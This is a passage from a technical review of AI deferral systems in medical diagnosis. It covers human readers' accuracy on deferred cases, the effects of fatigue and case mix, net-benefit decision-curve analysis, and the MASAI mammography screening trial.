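When Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data, that class made up a larger share of the deferred cases. On photographs of galaxies, its share rose from 51% to 90% with Realizable Surrogate and from 46% to 67% with Compare Confidence. On tweets labelled for hate speech, it rose from about half to about 90% with all three rules. Something similar could happen if a hospital where a disease is common used a model trained where the disease is rare.

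### The galaxy experiment

Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether an uneven mix of classes changes how well people classify images. The 226 participants were members of the public recruited online, not clinicians. They sorted 150 galaxy images, all deferred by Realizable Surrogate, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each class, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth ones. All three groups' images came from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the mix of classes but not in how hard each class was. Participants saw six examples of each class and did four practice trials, but nobody told them whether their answers were right.

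| List | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Balanced | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the other numbers. Participants did worse on whichever class was more common in their list. The fall in accuracy on smooth galaxies from 72% to 62% when they were common was highly significant, but the rise from 72% to 79% when they were rare was not. Accuracy did not change over the 150 images, so neither practice nor tiredness explains the result.

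With both classes weighted equally, the three groups had similar accuracy, from 72% to 75%. The lopsided lists mainly shifted errors from the rare class to the common one. Because the common class had nine times as many images, this shift lowered total accuracy by about ten points.

Participants seem to have expected roughly equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth images. The figures imply that they called 57% of images smooth when 90% were, and 40% smooth when 10% were. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have called 67% and 27% smooth, respectively.

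### The prevalence effect and the test-taker's effect

Participants did better on the rare galaxies, which is the opposite of what psychologists usually find with rare targets. In the prevalence effect, people miss a target more often when it appears in 10% of images or fewer than when it is common. They get used to finding nothing, so they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Pesenti and colleagues cite examples from laboratory experiments, airport security and breast screening.

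Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect fits better. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt the next "B" because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. If they switch, they may give up a correct answer.

As evidence, Pesenti and colleagues looked at trials where participants switched answers. With the lopsided lists, but not the balanced one, these switches were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. But part of this pattern would appear even if earlier answers had no influence. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run is more likely to consist of "smooth" answers and so to end with a switch to "non-smooth", and about 80% of all "non-smooth" answers in that group were wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and they do not regard it as conclusive.

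The galaxy result probably applies only partly to radiologists. Radiologists know from experience that most screening images are normal, and they learn the outcome of some of their cases. They also search an image for a small abnormality, which they can miss by stopping too soon, whereas a galaxy's shape is visible at a glance. For these reasons, the prevalence effect is probably the better guide to ordinary reading. But radiologists who start using a deferring system have no experience with the deferred cases and may expect far more disease in them than there is.

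In the chest X-ray example above, pneumothorax would be about four or five times as common in the deferred list as in ordinary reading, so the prevalence effect should lead to fewer missed cases and more false alarms than in the stored readings. If radiologists also assumed that about half of the deferred X-rays were abnormal, the test-taker's effect would add more false alarms. Nobody has measured the size of either effect in radiologists reading deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling users that the mix of cases may be uneven. A hospital could do this by telling its radiologists what share of deferred cases actually have disease.

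### Knowing that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what people should be told about a deferral. The task was to decide whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera contained an animal. The deferral rule selected about 1% of the photographs for deferral, and the researchers chose 80 of these so that the model was right on exactly half. The 198 participants, again members of the public, judged all 80. For each photograph, they saw a message that the model had deferred, the model's answer, both, or neither.

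| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues believe that participants took it to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not record how long people spent on the photographs. Two experts who worked with these photographs took the same test, and both did better with the message.

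Each participant saw the message on only half of the photographs, which made those photographs stand out. In a hospital, every case on the deferred list would carry the message, and any extra care it prompted might fade within weeks.

The experiment also shows that average accuracy on ordinary cases can be a misleading guide to accuracy on deferred ones. Individual volunteers had earlier labelled about 96% of all the photographs correctly, compared with 58% for the participants who judged the deferred ones without any message. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had chosen photographs that were hard for the model, but a gap this big must come largely from the photographs. A replay that uses stored answers to the same deferred cases can account for their difficulty, but not for the effect of the message.

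The study of 259 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, described earlier, is the most direct medical test of the assumption. When the system withheld its prediction for a condition that needed treatment, clinicians failed to treat it 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rate of unnecessary treatment was almost the same with deferral (41%) as without AI (40%). Overall accuracy was 55% with deferral and 62% without AI, a difference that chance could explain.

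Clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the model had ruled a condition out, but some may still have taken it that way. Or the conditions for which they did see a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Most of the systems in earlier sections withhold all predictions about a deferred patient, which rules out the second effect, so the increase in missed treatment might be smaller with them. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), but unlike Bondi's participants, they did not become more accurate.

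Every clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it, so the comparison between the two also includes any effect of practice or tiredness. The two groups that saw AI were randomised and worked at the same stage of the survey. Their rates of missed treatment were almost equal, at 42% with deferral and 41% with every prediction shown, but unnecessary treatment was much lower with deferral (41% against 55%).

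Experience with decision-support tools may also matter. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. If experience explains the difference, a hospital that measures its clinicians' performance in the first month of deferral will get a worse result than it would a year later.

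### Seeing the model's answer

In the wildlife experiment, showing participants the model's answer lowered their accuracy by about two points on average. Compared with having no information, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Photographs that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for people too, so participants were least sure of themselves, and most easily swayed, where the model was wrong.

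At these rates, showing clinicians the model's answer would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. It was right on 50% of the photographs in the experiment and on 58% of all the photographs the rule deferred. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model would have been right on 71% of deferred cases, so showing its answer would produce a small gain if clinicians reacted the same way. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that showing the answer will have the same effect under a different deferral rule.

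Radiologists also do worse when they see an uncertain prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the radiology experiment behind the Collab-CXR data. Its 227 radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from the reference standard.

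The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their estimates 18% closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave the finding an intermediate probability. Most deferral rules send clinicians the cases with intermediate probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to radiologists underweighting the AI's information and ignoring its overlap with their own. In the best-fitting statistical model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where correct use of both would give each a weight of 1. Underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI's information; the harm came from ignoring the overlap. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 30% probability of disease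 because of that shadow. If the disease is usually rare, 30% looks like new evidence for it, and the radiologist becomes more suspicious. A radiologist who allowed for the overlap might become less suspicious, because the AI's estimate already accounts for the shadow and is still only 30%.

Clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the reference standard. This small gain matters for a replay because many datasets contain readings of the image alone. Clinicians can usually look up a deferred patient's history, so readings made without it will tend to understate how well they perform.

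Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion about how to divide cases between radiologists and the AI comes from a replay. The radiologists in their experiment read ordinary lists, with no deferral rule choosing their cases. For airspace opacity, when a missed finding counted as a very serious error, the best policy sent 51% of cases to a radiologist, mostly without the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that assigns cases this way may change how difficult people expect their cases to be, and they leave the question to future work.

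### Fatigue

Accuracy also varies with the time of day and the number of cases read. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A 1997 study of mammogram reading found that the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

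A stored reading reflects how tired the clinician was at the time. A radiologist might read a mammogram better as the 20th in a deferred list than as the 90th in the original session, unless a list with few easy cases is more tiring.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral rule that accounts for the expert's fatigue. The rule receives the image and the number of cases it has already sent to the expert that day. If the expert is now likely to do worse than the model, the rule can leave the model to decide a hard case that it would have deferred earlier. Training rewards each correct final decision and keeps the deferral rate within set limits.

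The experts were simulations rather than real clinicians. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then declined along an S-shaped curve and recovered overnight. The table gives accuracy averaged over all deferral rates.

| Images | Best earlier method | Fatigue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Mouse bone | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 63.3% | 64.4% |

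The gain depended on how quickly the experts tired. On the everyday objects, the gain was 5.0 points when the experts tired rapidly and 0.8 points when they stayed fresh. Every method in this comparison was trained for each pattern of fatigue.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the 1997 mammography curve to simulated experts reading colon tissue, and their rule again did best. Using this curve makes the assumed rate of decline more plausible. But the simulated experts' chance of error depended only on their workload, so they were as likely to misread an easy slide as a hard one. Every case also tired them equally. Neither assumption holds for real clinicians, and a deferred list differs most from an ordinary one in how difficult and tiring its cases are.

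Mou and colleagues' rule uses a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, rather than assuming a particular curve. In tests with simulated experts, including a radiologist whose accuracy on chest X-rays drifted over a working week, it outperformed an ordinary deferral rule. In practice, such a rule can learn only from deferred cases, and only after someone has checked the expert's answers. If a biopsy result takes a week to arrive, the rule cannot use it to detect that a radiologist is tired this morning. Mou and colleagues did test late and missing feedback, but for fatigue within a single day, a hospital would probably have to rely on the clock or a count of cases read.

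### Which recorded readings an evaluator can reuse

The influences above are large enough to decide whether a deferring system is worth having. In the example of 1,000 patients, the system makes 84 errors, compared with 98 for the model alone. The table applies changes from the studies above to the clinician's readings of the 200 deferred patients.

| Change in the clinician's readings | Source of the figure | System errors |
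|---|---|---|
| None | Stored readings | 84 |
| 3.5 points more accurate after a deferral message | Bondi and colleagues | 77 |
| 11 points more disease missed after a deferral message | Jabbour and colleagues | 88 |
| 12 points more disease missed after 100 readings | 1997 mammography study | 89 |
| 10 points less accurate on the commoner class, here healthy patients | Pesenti and colleagues | 100 |
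| 11 points lower specificity in the late morning | Study of 197 radiologists | 102 |

These figures come from different people and tasks, so they indicate only how large the error in a replay could be. The last two changes would leave the system worse than the model alone. They lower performance the most because 160 of the 200 deferred patients are healthy.

Stored readings from routine practice remain the right data for the "always defer" control, because clinicians read every case under that control, as they normally do. The stored readings are also good enough for discarding weak deferral rules. If one rule makes 40 fewer errors than another on the same readings, a moderate change in clinicians' behaviour is unlikely to make it the worse of the two, provided both rules send clinicians a similar number and mix of cases.

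A replay of recorded readings gives only a provisional estimate of the whole system's accuracy. At a minimum, the clinicians must have had the same information they would have in the planned system. Readings made with the AI's prediction on display are unsuitable if the planned system will hide it when deferring, and readings of images alone are unsuitable if the doctor will also have the patient's history. If the records include the time and order of the readings, an evaluator can also check whether accuracy fell during a session.

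An evaluator can measure the change in behaviour by having the same clinicians read the same deferred cases twice, once scattered through an ordinary list and once in a deferred list with the planned message. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The break seems to have worked, because predictions the radiologists had seen in an earlier session did not influence their later estimates. Half of the clinicians should start with the deferred list, so that practice does not favour either condition. Adding a deferred list without the message would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the mix of cases.

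Such a study would need about 290 deferred patients with the disease per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 59%, if each condition used different patients. In the example, finding that many would take more than 7,000 patients per condition. The study would need fewer if clinicians read the same patients' cases in both conditions.

A reading study doesn't reproduce the pressure of real decisions or the workload of a real day, so evaluators have to measure clinicians' sensitivity and specificity on deferred cases while the deferral rule is in use, with the normal staff, display and number of cases. The results apply only to the threshold in use at the time. If the hospital later lowers its deferral rate from 20% to 10%, its clinicians will receive fewer cases, a different proportion of which will have disease, and the hospital will need to measure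 their accuracy again.

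## From diagnostic errors to patient benefit and harm

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the treatment works. So a hospital that has measured how accurately its clinicians diagnose deferred cases in routine use may still not know how much its patients gain from deferral.

### The chain from result to health outcome

*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) divides the path from a test to patient benefit or harm into five steps. A clinic carries out the test. A doctor considers the result, combines it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, and chooses a treatment. The patient then receives the treatment. The paper gives examples of trials in which one of these steps failed.

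The test may not give a usable result. Among patients with acute chest pain, an electrical recording of the heart during exercise was inconclusive more often than an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors therefore referred more of the patients who had the electrical recording for coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A deferred case can also lead to an invasive test if the clinician cannot reach a diagnosis either.

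Doctors may also receive a result and do nothing with it. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of software that searches health records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase new dementia diagnoses (10.3% of patients with it, 12.4% without) or assessments for dementia (27.8% with it, 29% without). New diagnoses rose only when the researchers combined the software with patients' own reports, reaching 15.4%.

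In a lung cancer trial, PET scans identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to help. The scans did not reduce the share of patients who had their chests opened, because surgeons still preferred to confirm the spread with the usual operation.

The last link is the treatment's effect on health. MRI finds additional breast tumours that conventional imaging misses, and women with these findings often have more extensive surgery. But it is uncertain whether the extra surgery improves their health, as Staub, Lord and colleagues point out in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (2012). In a bladder cancer trial, by contrast, fluorescent light revealed more tumours than white light did, doctors treated them at the first diagnosis, and fewer patients had a recurrence.

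AI has improved a health outcome in at least one large trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another 2026 review, describes software that warned doctors when a patient's heart recording suggested a high risk of death. The trial included 15,965 hospital patients. In the group with warnings, 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Most of the reduction was among patients whom the software classified as high risk. Doctors still made every decision, so the trial tested advice rather than deferral.

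A test can also affect patients without changing their treatment. In one trial, patients with lower back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than patients who only saw a doctor. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that harmless abnormalities on the X-ray gave patients a reason to think of themselves as ill.

### Expected benefit with deferral

To compare whole systems by what patients gain, an evaluator can put a value on each kind of result and add them up:

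expected benefit = true positives × benefit of treatment − false positives × harm of each − reviews × cost of each − benefit lost through delay

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, credits Peirce with a formula that contains the first two terms. The other two terms account for deferral, which takes up clinicians' time and makes some patients wait.

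Suppose a detected disease adds 1 to the score, a false positive subtracts 0.05 and a review subtracts 0.005. These values are the penalties from the earlier rule for single cases, divided by 20. Before accounting for delay, the scores for the 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Deferring system | Model alone | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients detected | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| False positives | 69 | 77 | 106 |
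| Reviews | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Calculation | 85 − 3.45 − 1 | 79 − 3.85 | 82 − 5.3 − 5 |
| Score | 80.55 | 75.15 | 71.7 |

The deferring system is worth as much as detecting about 81 diseased patients with no false alarms and no reviews. The clinician alone detects three more diseased patients than the model alone but scores lower, mainly because of the 1,000 reviews. If the penalty for each review were less than about 0.0016, the clinician alone would score higher than the model alone. The deferring system's lead over the model alone is less sensitive to this penalty, which would have to exceed 0.032 to remove it.

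The scores assume that doctors act on every positive result. But they may trust a model's result less than a colleague's, as the surgeons did with PET. If doctors ignored 16% of the model's positive results and none of the clinician's, the deferring system would score no better than the clinician alone.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The cost of 0.05 for a false positive is a judgement, and doctors and patients will disagree about it. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to handle this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. For that person, an unnecessary biopsy costs one ninth of what finding a cancer is worth. With N patients and a threshold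 of t, this gives

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) applies the formula to 100 men with a raised PSA level. If all of them have a biopsy, doctors find 25 high-grade prostate cancers and do 75 unnecessary biopsies. If doctors use a second marker to choose whom to biopsy, they find 22 of the cancers and do 50 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 16.7% for biopsying everyone and 16.4% with the marker, so using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. At a threshold of 20%, the figures are 6.3% and 9.5%, so the marker is worth using.

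A decision curve plots net benefit against the thresholds that reasonable people might choose. It normally includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one, because a test that does worse than either is not worth using.

The standard formula counts only true and false positives, so it leaves out the clinician's time. Vickers and colleagues allow for "test harm". Investigators state the largest number of tests they would do to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtract 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. A limit of 30 MRI scans per cancer gives a test harm of 0.033. The 0.005 deducted for review corresponds to a limit of 200 reviews per true case.

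Test harm falls on everyone who has the test, but only deferred patients have a review, so the cost has to be multiplied by the deferral rate. Delay affects only the diseased patients whom a clinician detects after deferral. With these two terms, the formula becomes

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t) − deferral rate × c − (true positives after deferral / N) × λ

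where c is the cost of a review and λ is the share of the treatment's benefit that patients lose by waiting. Ordinary test harm lowers the whole curve by the same amount. The deferral term may not, because the best range of probabilities for deferral moves with the threshold, so an evaluator should recalculate the deferral rate at each point.

In the example, a false-positive cost of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients at this and other thresholds, assuming no loss from delay and holding everyone's diagnoses fixed. The last column shows a strategy in which every deferred patient goes to further tests without a clinician's reading.

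| Threshold | Further tests for everyone | Clinician alone | Model alone | Deferring system | Further tests for all deferred patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| 4.8% | 55.0 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 87.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 65.2 | 70.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| 20% | −125 | 50.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 | 47.8 |

The deferring system does better than either the model or the clinician alone at every threshold in the table. At the 4.8% threshold, however, patients would do even better if the hospital skipped the clinician's reading and tested everyone the model defers.

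*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model does better than treating everyone if the patients it classifies as negative have a disease rate below the threshold. The same check works for a subgroup. Of the 140 deferred patients whom the clinician declares healthy, 8.6% have the disease. Anyone who wants further tests at a 4.8% risk should want them for these patients too. The clinician's reading spares 128 healthy people further tests, which at this threshold offsets 6.4 missed cases, but it misses 12.

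The clinician's reading becomes worthwhile at thresholds above about 9%, where unnecessary tests count for more. It may also be necessary if the hospital is short of scanners, because testing all the deferred patients would raise the number of positive results from 154 to 294. A study that compared deferral only with the model alone and the clinician alone would miss the option of testing all the deferred patients.

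With 1,000 patients, chance could also explain the system's lead of 5.4 over the model alone. If the model's and the clinician's errors are unrelated within the diseased and healthy groups, the 95% confidence interval for this lead runs from about −3 to 14. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that someone choosing between reasonable options should generally take the one with the highest expected value, even if the difference is not statistically significant. But Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, accept that clinicians may want more certainty before they give up an established practice, and a hospital that plans to stop reading some of its images has good reason to want more certainty too.

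### Delay and limited clinician capacity

If waiting for a clinician removes a share λ of the treatment's benefit, the 28 diseased patients detected after deferral lose a total of 28λ. The deferring system then scores 80.55 − 28λ, which is lower than the model's score of 75.15 without deferral when λ is more than 5.4/28, or about 19%. The system's sensitivity and specificity remain 85% and 92.3%, because both measures count a late diagnosis as correct.

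The longest wait this allows depends on the disease. If each week of waiting removed 1% of the original benefit, deferral would do better than the model alone for waits of up to 19 weeks. At 5% a week, the limit would be less than four weeks.

In a hospital where clinicians read every case, delay has the opposite effect on the comparison with current practice. All 82 diseased patients whom the clinician detects would have to wait, and the clinician alone would score 71.7 − 82λ. The deferring system gives 57 diseased patients an immediate answer, so its lead over the clinician grows as waiting becomes more harmful.

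Trials show that time can matter as much as accuracy. Patients who caught pneumonia while on a ventilator got results 2.8 days earlier from a rapid antibiotic test than from the standard test, and had fewer days of fever and mechanical ventilation. *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing* (Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 2015) describes an emergency department trial in which injured patients who had a bedside ultrasound scan reached surgery after an average of 57 minutes instead of 166, and fewer of them had serious complications.

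Getting a result sooner does not help patients if doctors still wait for a slower one before treating them. In a trial on chest infections, a fast genetic test for viruses and bacteria did not lead to earlier treatment because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results. Similarly, a model's immediate answer would not speed up treatment if the next doctor waited for a radiologist's report.

The delay also depends on how many cases the system defers. Suppose clinicians can read 20 deferred cases a day and the model sends them 25. The queue grows by five cases a day, so each day's new patients wait a quarter of a day longer than the previous day's. If each working day of waiting removed 1% of the treatment's benefit, the loss for new patients would exceed the 19% limit after about 77 working days, even though neither the model nor the clinicians had become less accurate.

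A fixed penalty per review cannot represent such a queue, because each extra deferral also delays the patients behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that the penalty for one more deferral never falls as the queue gets longer. The best rule therefore defers a case only if the queue is shorter than a limit that depends on the model's confidence. A hospital cannot find that limit by tuning its deferral rule on stored cases, because those data contain no queue.

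### Which disease the system finds

Sensitivity counts every diseased patient equally, although some misses are more serious than others, as in the Danish chest X-ray study. Two deferring systems with the same sensitivity can differ in how serious their misses are.

Overdiagnosis makes the problem worse. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* defines it as the detection of cancers that would never cause symptoms or death if left untreated. Published estimates range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on how researchers measure it. Because a biopsy confirms the cancer, every accuracy table counts an overdiagnosed patient as a true positive, even though treatment can only harm that patient.

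Suppose that 30 of the 100 diseased patients in the example have such harmless cancers, and that the harm of treating one is 0.2. Two systems each detect 85 cancers, produce 69 false positives and require 200 reviews.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cancers detected | 70 | 55 |
| Harmless cancers detected | 15 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Score | 62.55 | 44.55 |

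The difference of 18 is twice the deferring system's advantage over the clinician alone, and it would not appear in any comparison of sensitivity or specificity.

Nobody can tell from a biopsy whether a particular patient's cancer would have caused symptoms, but researchers can choose a target closer to the cancers likely to cause harm. Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011) argue for clinically relevant targets in *Target practice*. In prostate cancer, for example, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg count only high-grade cancer as disease and treat the detection of low-grade cancer as overdiagnosis. A deferral study could report sensitivity for high-grade cancers separately and break it down by retained and deferred cases. If slow-growing cancers look typical and aggressive ones look ambiguous, the model will keep the slow-growing cancers and defer the aggressive ones, so the clinician's mistakes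 and the delay will affect the patients they can harm most.

We cannot tell from AITIC's count of 30 extra cancers how many of the women benefited. A later fall in interval cancers would suggest that some of the extra cancers were dangerous.

Finding even a dangerous disease early is not worthwhile if treatment does little. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worthwhile only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, the same as the risk of the side effect. If the drug lowered the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

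In the example of 1,000 patients, the deferring system loses its advantage over the model alone if the benefit of treatment is less than a tenth of what was assumed, because the six additional detections no longer justify the 200 reviews. If treatment has no benefit, all three options score below zero, so patients would be better off without the test.

### When accuracy is sufficient evidence

Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in 2006 that accuracy studies are sufficient, without new treatment trials, if a new test is safer or more specific than the old one and similarly sensitive. Such a test finds the same disease with less harm or fewer false positives, and earlier trials have shown whether treating that disease helps.

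A more sensitive test finds extra cases, and those earlier trials may not have included patients like them. Accuracy is then enough only if the extra cases are the same kind of disease as the cases the older test found, or if treatment works equally well across different kinds. Otherwise, Lord, Irwig and Simes would wait for a randomised trial of treatment in patients whose disease only the new test detects.

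Staub and colleagues turn this into a checklist. For a more sensitive test, the additional patients it detects must have a high enough risk to justify treatment, the treatment must lower that risk as much as it does in other patients, and the harm to patients with false positive results must be acceptable. For a more specific test, the treatment or further testing that patients avoid must carry some risk, and the harm to the patients the test misses must be acceptable. Researchers usually know the least about the missed patients.

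One of their examples is a rapid blood-clotting test that helps anaesthetists decide who needs a transfusion during surgery. A false negative should do little harm, because an anaesthetist who sees a patient bleeding abnormally will give the transfusion anyway. When a model wrongly clears a patient, the patient has similar protection only if symptoms appear while the disease is still treatable.

### The case for outcome trials

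Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn against using a test's accuracy as a substitute for its effect on patients' health. A test affects patients through its accuracy, but also through the procedure itself, the timing of care, and how patients and doctors respond to the result. A trial that follows patients from the test through treatment includes all of these effects. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of health technology agencies' guidance, reports that the agencies agree a test must be accurate and also change care in a way that improves patients' health.

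Changes in care are not a reliable substitute for health outcomes either. In a large sample of trials, a test's effects on further testing and treatment did not correlate with its effects on patients' health, according to an analysis cited in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which examined diagnostic prediction rules. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks object that this analysis was based on the assumption that tests help only by being more accurate. For instance, the injured patients who had bedside ultrasound also had fewer CT scans, but they did better because they reached surgery sooner.

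Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks also urge caution before starting such trials, because most patients get the same treatment whichever test they have. If 20% of patients have the disease and one test is 20 percentage points more sensitive, only 4% of patients are affected. They calculate that a trial of the tests would need 25 times as many patients as a trial of the treatment. That number is probably too low, since the unaffected patients also add random variation. The 49 trials of diagnostic tests in the analysis had a median of 372 patients.

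The problem is severe for deferral. Suppose treatment reduces the death rate from a disease from 20% to 10%. A trial of the treatment would need about 200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. In the example, 11.5 of every 1,000 patients would die of the disease with the deferring system and 12.1 with the model alone. Detecting that difference would take about half a million patients per group.

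As an alternative, Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks recommend modelling, which combines separate evidence on each link in the chain. The expected-benefit formula is a simple model of this kind. Its weakness is that it relies on a guess for any link that nobody has measured, such as the effect of waiting.

### Which conditions a deferring system meets

A rule-out system meets the condition about the kind of disease almost automatically, because clinicians still make every positive diagnosis. Treatment should therefore work as well as before if they read deferred cases as they would in an ordinary list. It remains unclear how much harm comes to patients the system wrongly clears, and accuracy figures alone do not measure this.

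A system that also diagnoses disease meets the condition for deferred cases but not necessarily for retained ones. In the example, the model detects 57 of the 60 diseased patients it keeps, and the clinician would have detected 54. The model therefore finds between three and six patients whom the clinician would miss, so at most six of the system's 85 detections need new evidence that treatment helps. The system also has 37 fewer false positives than the clinician alone. For a disease with an effective treatment, these results are fairly good evidence of benefit, provided that the model does not miss more dangerous cases than the clinician would.

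The two parts of AITIC's strategy need different evidence. Triage mainly needs evidence about what would happen to women like the 11 whose cancers it missed. The AI-supported readings mainly need evidence, which Lord, Irwig and Simes would ask for, about whether treatment helps women like those with the 54 extra cancers.

Further measurement is needed to show whether either kind of system meets the conditions on timing and on doctors' responses. Researchers often study a test's effect on care by asking doctors for their treatment plan before and after they see the result. Staub and colleagues note that this works only for a test added to existing ones. It cannot work for retained cases, because no clinician makes a plan before the model answers. A hospital can instead switch deferral on for randomly chosen days and record how long patients wait for treatment, how often doctors repeat a reading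 the model has already done, and how many of the model's positive results lead to further tests. Differences in these outcomes affect far more patients than differences in deaths do, so detecting them takes a much smaller trial.

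## Patient outcomes in screening trials

Two Swedish trials followed women for about two years after AI had helped decide how closely to examine them for breast cancer. In MASAI, the AI determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. In ScreenTrustMRI, it identified high-risk women whose mammograms looked normal, and the researchers offered some of them an MRI scan. In both trials, radiologists read every mammogram.

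### The design of MASAI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. They excluded 19 from the analysis.

The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

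MASAI therefore tested how much human reading a mammogram needs, not whether AI can diagnose by itself. If the software scored a cancer too low, one radiologist still looked at the woman's images, but a second did not. Under AITIC's AI strategy, nobody would have looked at them. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's first author, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

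### Workload, detection and recall

The table combines the trial's final results with earlier analyses, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises. The recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
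| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Recall rate (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

AI support reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because every mammogram still had at least one reader. If workload means the number of readings, a 44.2% reduction implies that about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group had a second reading.

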